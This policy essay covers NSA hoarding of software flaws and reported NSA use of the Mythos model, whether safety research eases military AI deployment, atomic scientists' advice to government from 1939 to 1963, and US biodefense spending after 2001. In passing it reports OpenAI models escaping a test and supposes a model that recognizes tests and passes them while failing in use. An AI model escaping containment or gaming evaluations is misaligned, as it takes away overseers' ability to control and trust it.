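EternalBlue, a National Security Agency (NSA) hacking tool, shows how this can go wrong. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows' file-sharing software. Former officials told the Washington Post in May 2017 that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years and gathered extraordinary intelligence with it. Some officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

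The NSA must therefore have had the flaw by about 2012. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that from 2010 to 2013 only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it held, and that it did so internally. The agency that was using EternalBlue probably also made the initial decision to keep the flaw secret. The government has not said whether the full board ever considered the flaw. If the board followed its rules, it decided again each year to keep the flaw secret.

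The NSA then lost the tool. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking the agency's hacking tools in 2016 (Dark Reading, *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, 2017). The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix on March 14, 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and on May 12 attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack. Flashpoint (2017) describes NotPetya, another destructive program, which spread through Windows the following month.

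WannaCry struck two months after Microsoft released the fix, and computers with the fix were safe from EternalBlue, so much of the damage was due to slow patching. But if the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, computer owners would have had five years to install the fix. The one-day rule is also too narrow, since it takes effect when somebody exploits a flaw. It should also take effect when somebody steals a tool that uses the flaw.

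The White House published a revised charter in November 2017, amid what The Washington Times (2017) called growing concern about the government's hoarding of such tools. The charter favors disclosure unless there is an "overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

### How many flaws does the government keep?

Officials have long said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released the first count around the start of 2025. Its *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, including ten that they had reviewed in earlier years and then reconsidered. ODNI could not say how many of the 39 the makers had patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

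The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If it held in 2023, agencies reviewed about 43 flaws and kept about four. A 2017 RAND study of one collection of zero-days found that they typically lasted around seven years. If agencies kept four a year and each lasted that long, they would build up a stock of nearly thirty. This estimate is very rough. The real stock could be larger because the process exempts flaws that agencies buy under nondisclosure agreements or get from foreign governments under similar terms. The percentage also counts every flaw equally, though one flaw like EternalBlue can matter more than dozens of minor ones.

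AI probably makes it riskier to keep a software flaw secret. RAND estimated that outsiders had found about 5.7% of the flaws in its collection after a year. At that rate, a flaw has about a 75% chance of staying secret for five years. If AI models raised the rate to a hypothetical 40% a year, the chance would fall below 8%. Nobody knows the current rate, but in testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a witness expected that attackers were already using zero-days developed with AI.

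Melissa Hathaway, who worked on cybersecurity for Presidents Bush and Obama, wants governments and companies to coordinate the disclosure and repair of flaws before adversaries exploit them, according to a summary of her article reproduced in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026). An intelligence agency might instead reason that if each flaw stays secret for a shorter time, the agency needs a steady supply of new ones, which AI can provide. Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who has worked on cyber strategy for CISA, told Zetter he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default.

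### What do spy agencies do with the new models?

The NSA attacks foreign networks and defends American ones, so its offensive teams could also use a model it acquires for defense. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had labeled the company a supply chain risk. Axios couldn't establish how the NSA was using the model.

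Two days later Axios reported that CISA, the civilian agency responsible for cyber defense, did not have the model. The reason is unclear, but an agency that conducts offensive operations had the strongest flaw-finding model before CISA did.

In early June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed a handful of engineers inside the NSA to help it use and customize Mythos. Other outlets repeated the story with different degrees of confidence. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* said the agency was apparently using the model for offense, while Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, wrote that Anthropic was helping to bring the model into offensive operations. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations, report claims*, the Financial Times's sources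 did not know whether the engineers were assisting any active operation, but they expected the model to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran.

The same month, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the NSA had been testing the security of internal networks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the agency's testers had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defenders, and lost access after the Commerce Department's export order.

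Such a test is defensive, but its results may be used for offense. Classified networks run much of the same commercial software as everyone else's. If the model finds a new flaw in that software, the NSA can report it to the maker or exploit it abroad. The equities process should apply, since it covers flaws found by the government and its contractors. However, none of these accounts establishes whether the NSA submitted any flaws that Mythos found, or how many it kept.

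These reports are good evidence that the NSA used Mythos to test its own defenses, and weaker evidence that it prepared to use the model for attacks. They don't show that any American agency has attacked a target through a flaw that an AI model found. The evidence is limited because most of the sources are anonymous and the operations would be secret.

There is even less evidence on other military uses. RUSI mentions claims that AI models supported the American operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but doesn't say what they did. Official statements focus on defense. On December 2, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but urged industry to upgrade quickly. The NSA also breaks foreign codes,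 so it could have a use for the same discoveries. The companies made these discoveries, and the equities process doesn't cover what a company finds on its own.

Supporters of offensive use also have a reasonable argument. Uren (2026) argues in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* that the NSA and Cyber Command need models from every American AI company because nobody knows which company will have the best model next. Chinese state hackers have already used an American model to automate attacks, so refusing to supply the NSA would not keep AI out of cyber conflict. But these are reasons to have an offensive capability, and a company that accepts them should not describe the work as defense.

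### Could safety research make weapons easier to field?

A researcher who publishes a better way to make models follow instructions can't choose who uses it. *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* (2024) points out that the usual training methods encourage the answers a trainer prefers and discourage others, whatever those preferences are. A military could use them to train a model to write propaganda or cyberweapons. The essay compares official secrecy to a one-way mirror, because agencies can use every published advance but outsiders can't see what the agencies do with it. The best secret model should therefore be at least as capable as the best public one.

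That last inference is doubtful, because a published method isn't enough to build a leading model. Building one also takes a great many chips and the company's own data and code. When parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June, Defense One's sources thought the agency might still have earlier versions, but they didn't mention the agency having a better model of its own.

The argument about reliability is stronger. In February 2026 Dario Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models in fully autonomous weapons because he considered today's models too unreliable. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted. If a weapon isn't being used because its model is unreliable, research that makes the model more reliable helps bring the weapon into use.

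The usual reply is that the military will deploy AI anyway, so its systems should be reliable. The Patriot accidents support this, since better software could have saved both the American soldiers and the allied aircrews. Whether this holds for AI depends on how commanders respond to more reliable systems. Suppose an army uses a targeting system 10,000 times a year, and the system makes one fatal error per 1,000 uses, or ten a year. If researchers cut the error rate to one in 4,000, there would be two or three a year. But if commanders then trusted the system enough to use it 100,000 times a year, there would be 25.

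The reply is therefore most convincing for systems the military already uses widely, and Hegseth's memo on faster adoption suggests there will be many of these. It is least convincing for weapons commanders hold back because they don't trust them. Counting errors also leaves out the people a reliable weapon kills on purpose, and making weapons more reliable doesn't settle whether an army should be killing those people.

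### Does the language of safety license deployment?

An army might also field an unreliable system because somebody has called it safe. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism". They say these groups replace the established terms and methods of safety engineering with vaguer ones, which help to justify using AI in war.

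Safety engineers begin by asking how much risk people will accept from a system. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed to it. He thought experts should estimate risks, while the public and its representatives decide which ones to accept. Once the limit is set, engineers have to show that the system stays within it. In one common scale for safety equipment, the lowest level allows up to one failure in ten times the equipment is needed, and the strictest at most one in 10,000.

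The Pentagon's own standard, MIL-STD-882, ranks hazards by severity and probability. On its sample scale, a hazard that could kill someone counts as high risk if it has at least a one in 1,000 chance of occurring during the system's life. The department can still accept a high risk if a senior official approves it.

| | Established safety standards | AI labs' frameworks, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
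| Subject | One system in a specified use | A general model with many possible uses |
| Limit | How likely a given harm may be | What a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards |
| Who sets the limit | Regulators, legislators or military officials | The company |
| Safety case | Evidence that a system is safe enough for its use | In Google DeepMind's framework, also a basis for setting the target |
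| Red-teaming | A staged attack that tests an organization's defenses | Attempts to draw harmful output from a model |

Khlaaf and Myers West are right to distinguish testing a model for catastrophic risks from testing whether it is reliable enough for military use. The frameworks they criticize refer to "large-scale catastrophe" without defining it or giving an acceptable probability. And finding that a model can't help an amateur make a virus doesn't show whether it can translate Arabic accurately. Khlaaf and Myers West cite reporting that Israeli forces used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite evidence that such models did poorly in Arabic, and that other targeting systems may have used the results. Errors compound in such a chain. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73%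 of the time.

But the older standards have limits too. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. They could run that many for translation, as long as the trials resembled wartime conditions, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. A model that recognizes tests could also pass every trial and still fail in use.

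Khlaaf and Myers West also treat misalignment as speculation, a position that became harder to defend after OpenAI's models escaped from a test. Their claim that such models can't solve problems unlike their training data also looks weaker now, since the joint statement of December 2 credits American models with solving some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. A model that can do that may still be unreliable in battle.

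Their weakest claim is that safety language has helped lower military standards. They point to Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that tested models' general capabilities instead of their safety in particular uses, and was replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". This shows that officials chose looser tests, but not that safety advocates persuaded them to. Vice President Vance has dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and Hegseth openly set out to remove obstacles in testing and certification, so neither needed safety language as cover.

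The charge could still prove true. The Pentagon wants to deploy new models within 30 days, and a buyer with that deadline may be tempted to accept a company's own safety report in place of military tests that the report was never meant to replace.

### Safeguards that would separate defense from offense

The clearest sign that work on software flaws is defensive is that the maker hears about the flaw and fixes it. Agencies that get a model for defense should submit every new flaw it finds to the equities process, and disclose it by a fixed date unless the board votes otherwise. An inspector general with the right clearances could check that they do. Congress could end the exemption for nondisclosure agreements and require the government to publish how many flaws it keeps and for how long. Only the reporting requirement is law, so a president can change the rest of the equities process. An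 aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zetter that the public can't see how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones.

Disclosing software flaws also has to come with money to fix them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that models that find flaws are powerful tools for defenders when someone quickly decides which flaws matter and fixes them. The government should therefore track how many flaws are patched as well as how many are disclosed.

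Researchers who help make a military system more reliable could ask for written limits, set before testing begins, on how it can be used and how often it can fail. Testers would need the power to stop deployment, and commanders would need new approval to use the system for any other purpose. AI companies could state in their safety reports which military uses they have not tested.

By this standard, the NSA's tests of its own networks count as defense if the software's makers learn what Mythos found. Customizing Mythos to break into Chinese networks would be offense, even if the agency got the model through a program for defenders.

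## What did the atomic scientists gain and lose by advising the nuclear state?

The physicists who built the atomic bomb also tried to influence what the US government did with it. Between 1939 and 1963 they warned presidents, sat on secret committees, lobbied Congress and met their Soviet counterparts. They helped start the bomb program, put it under civilian control and end most nuclear testing above ground. They could not prevent the attack on Japan, the arms race or the hydrogen bomb.

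### A warning about Germany

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. After German chemists split the uranium atom in late 1938, he feared that Hitler would get a bomb, and he urged other physicists to keep their results secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews research by Katja Grace, which found that this effort had limited success at best. In the summer of 1939, Szilard drafted a warning to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign.

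Roosevelt replied in October that he had set up a committee to study uranium, according to the Department of Energy's *einstein letter*. The committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, arranged $6,000 for graphite for tests but felt no urgency, according to *The Committee on Uranium, 1939*.

Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has "no doubt" that it was vital. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) doubts that the outcome would have been very different without it. By early 1941 the committee had concluded that a bomb was possible but unlikely any time soon. British scientists had calculated that a bomb would be much easier to build, and they sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to tell the Americans. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, then took the work away from the committee and sped it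 up. Wellerstein's account is more convincing because it explains why so little happened for two years after the letter.

Szilard wanted to beat Germany to the bomb, but the German program never came close to making one. The American program continued after that reason had gone. In March 1945 its commander, General Leslie Groves, recorded that he and the under secretary of war had agreed Germany's defeat would "remove the race element" but not the need to go ahead. Byers quotes the note in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (2002) and adds that few scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory asked whether they should continue. Joseph Rotblat, the best-known exception, left in late 1944.

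### Advice that came too late

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, tried to prevent a postwar arms race before anyone had tested a bomb. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to share atomic technology openly, including with the Soviet Union, as a step toward international control. Roosevelt listened sympathetically and Churchill was furious, but that September both signed a memorandum rejecting the idea. Einstein suggested that he and Bohr write to leading scientists abroad, but Bohr thought they should obey the wartime security rules.

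Szilard was no more successful. Roosevelt died in April 1945 with Einstein's request for a meeting unopened on his desk. Szilard then met James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable".

In May, Secretary of War Henry Stimson formed the Interim Committee to advise President Truman on the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton served as its scientific panel. The Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* recounts that Lawrence raised the idea of a harmless demonstration on May 31. Others feared that the bomb might fail or that Japan might move prisoners of war into the area. The next day the committee agreed to recommend using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible.

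Ten days later, seven scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the bomb project, sent Stimson a different recommendation. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, argued as follows:

1. Other countries' scientists knew the basic physics, so secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years.
2. A larger stockpile wouldn't make the country safe either, because a rival afraid of being outgunned would be tempted to strike first.
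3. Only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and an agreement required trust.
4. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy that trust, so the United States should first show the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island.
5. If no agreement was possible, the United States should still keep the bomb hidden for longer, since its lead would grow until the race began.

The atomic scientists expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States.

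Compton forwarded the report with a covering memo, which Byers thinks he wrote to weaken the report's effect. Four days later the scientific panel replied. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" and said that scientists had no "special competence" in political or military problems. But they also asked the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it. Although the panel had supported using the bomb, the Interim Committee reduced this request to a suggestion that Truman mention a new kind of weapon to the Soviets.

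In July Szilard and 69 others at the laboratory signed a petition to Truman arguing that an atomic attack would be unjustified unless Japan had first heard the surrender terms in detail and had a chance to accept them. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), neither Truman nor Stimson ever saw the petition. Groves had insisted on official channels, so Szilard gave it to Compton, who gave it to Groves's deputy, who gave it to Groves. Groves held it until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret.

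At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate Szilard's petition, saying that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Groves was looking for grounds to punish Szilard. He had written to Churchill's science adviser on July 4 to ask about him (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, 1945). Szilard escaped punishment, but most of the signers did not continue in weapons work after the war, because they failed to get clearance or objected to the work.

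Delivering the Chicago scientists' report sooner might not have helped. Historians cited by Byers believe that Truman decided on June 1 to use the bomb, before the scientists had finished writing. The scientists knew a great deal about the bomb but had to reach the president through people who disagreed with them.

### Civilian control

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public. In October 1945 Truman asked Congress to pass the May–Johnson bill, which would have created a powerful atomic commission. Many scientists at Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the project's Tennessee site, thought the army had designed the bill to keep control of research. They also objected to its penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaking security rules. The best-connected scientists disagreed. *The Manhattan Project* records that Bush and James Conant testified in favor, and that Lawrence,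 Fermi and, with misgivings, Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable.

The bill's opponents flooded the House committee with protests. Time's *The Atomic Age* wrote that they behaved like "the world's guilty men". In November they formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small Washington office and one secretary. Its allies included the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a labor federation, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, held up the bill with a parliamentary maneuver.

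Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote an alternative with the scientists' help. Truman signed it on August 1, 1946. It put five civilians in charge of the new Atomic Energy Commission and gave the armed forces a liaison committee with only an advisory role.

This was the scientists' clearest victory, won against the advice of the most famous among them, but it had limits. Last-minute changes added heavy punishments for revealing nuclear secrets, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The same law introduced the rule that weapons designs are secret even when worked out privately. The new commission did not slow the arms race either. By the summer of 1947 it was stepping up weapons research, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016). From Eisenhower's presidency on, the military held nearly all the finished weapons.

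### Could anyone have achieved international control?

While Congress debated the domestic law, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a board led by David Lilienthal to work out how countries could jointly control atomic energy. Oppenheimer was the leading scientist on the board. In March 1946 they published the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

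A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would struggle to tell a peaceful national program from a military one. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board therefore proposed that an international agency carry out the dangerous activities itself, from mining uranium to making bomb-grade material, and leave the rest to countries and companies. If a government then built or seized such a plant, everyone would know it wanted bombs. The board conceded that the plan would speed up the loss of the American monopoly, but thought the monopoly would end anyway.

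Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishments for violators that no great power could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and controls later. In July the US Navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini in the Pacific. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

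The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, according to a study by Benjamin Boudreaux and others that Hatz reviews. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose work Hatz also reviews, blame the plan's failure on several causes, including Cold War tension, fears about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. They still regard the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when governments seriously considered ideas that would normally seem naive.

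David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, doubts that any offer would have worked. He concluded that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Roosevelt and Churchill had followed Bohr's advice. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash program.

Baruch's additions made it easier for the Soviets to refuse, but the original plan would probably have failed too. Stalin would have had to let foreigners run mines and factories on Soviet soil, and many American officials did not want to give up their secrets. Nathan Sears's theory implies that national framing caused the failure, but these obstacles make that doubtful.

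### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test of 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, or "super", hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, for advice. The committee's members had the access that the Chicago scientists had lacked, and the commission nearly always took their technical advice.

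The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but they saw no military need for it, since the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its existing atomic bombs. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build it and hoped the example would limit war. Fermi and I. I. Rabi proposed asking other countries to make the same promise. The agreement would not need inspectors, because nobody could be sure a design worked without testing it, and other countries could probably detect a test from far away.

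In the same report, the committee asked for more bomb material and atomic weapons to use on the battlefield, so it was not against nuclear weapons in general.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that the scientists had strayed outside their jurisdiction by giving strategic advice, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. Oppenheimer and Fermi had said something similar about themselves in 1945, when their political views matched the government's. In a seven-minute meeting on January 31, 1950, Truman asked three advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and he approved the American program when they nodded.

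McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, examined Truman's decision to build the hydrogen bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, building the bomb or giving it up unilaterally, but that somebody should have offered a third. The United States could have proposed a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, monitored with the methods that had just detected the Soviet test. No one asked Fermi and Rabi to develop their idea, and neither pressed it.

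Bundy blamed secrecy for much of this. George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, did not know how many atomic bombs his country had. The committee's members kept silent as instructed, while supporters of the super lobbied hard. Senator McMahon, the scientists' ally in 1946, sent Truman a 5,000-word argument for the weapon.

Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a test ban. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. His account is strong evidence against the unconditional promise that Oppenheimer signed, but weaker evidence against a ban that the United States could have abandoned as soon as it detected a Soviet test.

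The danger in waiting may also have been small. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the United States could have started work on a hydrogen bomb after the first Soviet hydrogen test and still caught up in time. Bundy found the technical argument convincing, but he thought no president could have survived politically if accused of letting the Soviets get ahead.

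### The price of dissent

Oppenheimer dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb after Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, but this did not protect him. In late 1953 William Borden, who had helped McMahon write his argument for the bomb, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Oppenheimer did have old Communist associations and had lied to security officers about a wartime approach to him. But the government had known about both for years and had kept him as an adviser.

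One charge against Oppenheimer at his 1954 hearing was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Gordon Gray, the hearing board's chairman, called this irrelevant but wrote that an adviser must have a "genuine conviction" that the country needs the strongest possible offensive weapons. Bundy pointed out that President Eisenhower would have failed this test. The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer, and the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one to revoke his clearance, a day before it was due to expire. The Energy Department threw out that decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

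Oppenheimer had been an unusually accommodating insider. He had rejected the Franck Report, discouraged Szilard's petition and accepted the May–Johnson bill. His years of cooperation gave him influence but did not protect him when he opposed a weapon that powerful people wanted. Because officials could end a scientist's access without proving disloyalty, other advisers had a reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

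### The test ban of 1963

The scientists had more success with nuclear testing, where fallout gave the public a direct reason to care. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Four years later the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

Eisenhower had brought scientists into the White House in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. His new science advisers told him that a test ban could be verified, contradicting what Teller and the Atomic Energy Commission had told him. In 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed that about 180 monitoring stations could detect explosions down to roughly five kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

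New data soon suggested that small underground tests would be harder to tell from earthquakes than expected. Negotiators then argued about how many times a year inspectors could visit suspicious sites. The United States came down to seven visits, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

Some scientists tried to help from outside government through the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from rival countries talked privately. The conferences were named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists first met in 1957, and Rotblat organized them for many years. At a 1962 meeting, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that could replace some inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three of them. His offer didn't settle the dispute over inspections, but it shows that an idea from Pugwash could reach the top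 of the Soviet government.

In 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Other countries could detect the kinds of test it banned without entering Soviet territory, much as Fermi and Rabi had proposed in 1949. The treaty ended most fallout, but both countries then carried out more tests underground than they had conducted in all the years before.

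### What decided success?

| Attempt | Scientists' position | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Roosevelt, 1939 | Outside government | A bomb before Germany's | A slow committee, then a full program after British pressure |
| Franck Report and petition, 1945 | Inside the project, far from the decision | No surprise attack on Japan | Failed |
| Campaign against May–Johnson, 1945–46 | Public campaigners | Civilian control and free research | Civilian control with strict secrecy |
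| Acheson–Lilienthal report, 1946 | Official advisers | International ownership of dangerous plants | Failed |
| Advice on the hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Official advisers | No hydrogen bomb | Failed |
| Test ban, 1957–63 | Official advisers, campaigners and Pugwash | An end to testing | Tests moved underground |

The Chicago scientists gave their advice too late. The General Advisory Committee gave its advice three years before the first hydrogen bomb test and was still overruled, so good timing wasn't enough. The scientists also needed allies in government, but McMahon's change of sides shows that they couldn't always rely on them.

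Public pressure fits the results better. The scientists won limits on the nuclear program in 1946 and 1963, when many people outside the government knew about the issue and cared. In 1945 and 1949, secrecy kept the public out of the debate. Scientists also had influence when officials needed their help to answer technical questions, as with the British calculations in 1941 and the detection of tests after 1957. But scientists disagreed, so an official who disliked the White House advisers' answer could ask Teller instead.

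A less flattering explanation is that the scientists may have won only where the military had little to lose. Civilian control and the test ban both let the government keep building weapons, while the scientists' failures were all attempts to stop it from having or using one. With so few cases, it is hard to separate this explanation from the effect of public pressure.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

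Safety advocates who cite China's progress to win support for safety work could repeat Szilard's mistake. He warned of a German bomb to get the government's attention, but the German program turned out to be weak, and he couldn't stop the American one. Officials may also accept advice but drop the conditions attached to it, as the Interim Committee did with the advice of its scientific panel.

But the government owned the atomic bomb project and could classify nearly everything about it, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI and sell it to the public. Their staff can describe its dangers without breaking secrecy laws, though company agreements may restrict them, and outsiders can test many of the models. A company can also refuse a military customer and keep its other business, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, while Szilard had no product to withhold.

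Commercial development also creates a conflict of interest that the atomic scientists did not have. They wanted funding and influence but had no ownership stake in the bomb, whereas AI executives can profit from the chip controls and contracts they recommend.

Experts also agree less about the danger of AI, so officials can find one to support almost any policy. After Hiroshima, nobody doubted that atomic bombs could destroy cities. The atomic scientists' old organization, now called the Federation of American Scientists, held workshops on AI with more than 300 people, and its report *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three camps. One thinks AI is overhyped, another sees a powerful but manageable technology, and a third expects systems that could escape human control.

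Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite such differences, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. The test ban is probably an example. It worked because other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the open air. They can't observe work inside a data center that way, so verifying limits on AI would require something closer to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, with outsiders inside the facilities, which Stalin would not accept.

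## What does the growth of US biodefense after 2001 show about security funding?

Safety advocates who work with security agencies often hope that government money will follow, as it did in biodefense. After somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in the fall of 2001, the United States raised its spending on defenses against biological attack more than tenfold in four years. The money helped pay for vaccines and agencies that were later useful against COVID-19. It also paid for new laboratories, which no single agency counted. The FBI eventually concluded that the anthrax letters had come from a scientist at the Army's biodefense institute.

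### The letters and the money

The first known anthrax letters, postmarked September 18, 2001, a week after the September 11 attacks, went to NBC News and the New York Post. Two more, postmarked October 9, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the letters killed five people and sickened 17 others, and about 10,000 more took antibiotics as a precaution. The notes called for death to America and praised Allah, so the attackers seemed to be foreign terrorists.

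Congress responded with money. The figures below come from budget analyses that count somewhat different things, so only the general trend is reliable.

| Fiscal year | Federal biodefense funding | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $0.4 billion | Civilian programs |
| 2005 | $7.6 billion | Civilian programs, with $2.5 billion set aside for later purchases of medicines |
| 2009 | $8.2 billion | Civilian programs, with $2.2 billion set aside in the same way |
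| 2013 | $5.9 billion | Civilian programs |
| 2022 | $12.1 billion | Unclassified programs at 16 agencies, including some work on COVID-19 |

Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, estimate that US civilian biodefense funding totaled $78.8 billion from 2001 through the proposed budget for 2014. Only $13.9 billion was for programs devoted solely to biodefense. The rest was for programs that also had other purposes, such as basic research on infectious disease or preparing hospitals for disasters.

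Drug companies had little reason to develop an anthrax treatment that might never be used, so in 2004 Congress created Project BioShield, a $5.6 billion fund that guaranteed them a buyer for such medicines. This worked badly at first, because the government paid companies only when they delivered a product. In 2006 it canceled the program's largest contract, worth $877 million, after VaxGen, a small company, missed a deadline for its anthrax vaccine. Congress then created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to support companies during development.

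Much less money went to stopping other people from getting biological weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* summarizes an analysis that found this work received 2% of more than $36 billion. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found that prevention funding more than doubled between 2007 and 2009, but it started from that low level.

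For a long time, nobody was in charge of US biodefense as a whole. The government adopted its first single biodefense strategy in 2018, and Congress did not require a combined budget analysis until fiscal 2023. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) sorted that year's request by purpose, but about a quarter of the money didn't fit any category.

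### More laboratories, and no total

Scientists need special laboratories to work safely with dangerous pathogens. Biosafety level 3 laboratories handle agents such as anthrax, which can kill people who breathe them in. Level 4 laboratories, the highest level, handle agents such as Ebola, for which there may be no vaccine or treatment. After the 2001 anthrax letters, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases called the shortage of such laboratories the most notable gap in the country's defenses.

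As US biodefense grew, the number of level 4 laboratories in the country rose from five before the 2001 attacks to 15 by 2007, according to *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (Rhodes, 2007), testimony to Congress from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The 15 included some that had not opened, and GAO's fuller report two years later counted seven in operation.

The auditors could count the level 4 laboratories because there were so few. When they asked 12 federal agencies for the total number of level 3 and 4 laboratories, none knew, and none was responsible for finding out. The government had good information about laboratories that it funded or that had registered to hold pathogens on an official list of "select agents", but it knew much less about the others.

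The growth in the number of people with access to dangerous pathogens is also hard to measure, because before 2002 federal law regulated the transfer of select agents between laboratories but didn't require every laboratory that held them to register. The Federal Select Agent Program now runs the registry, and the FBI checks everyone who applies for access. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people at 230 organizations had approval.

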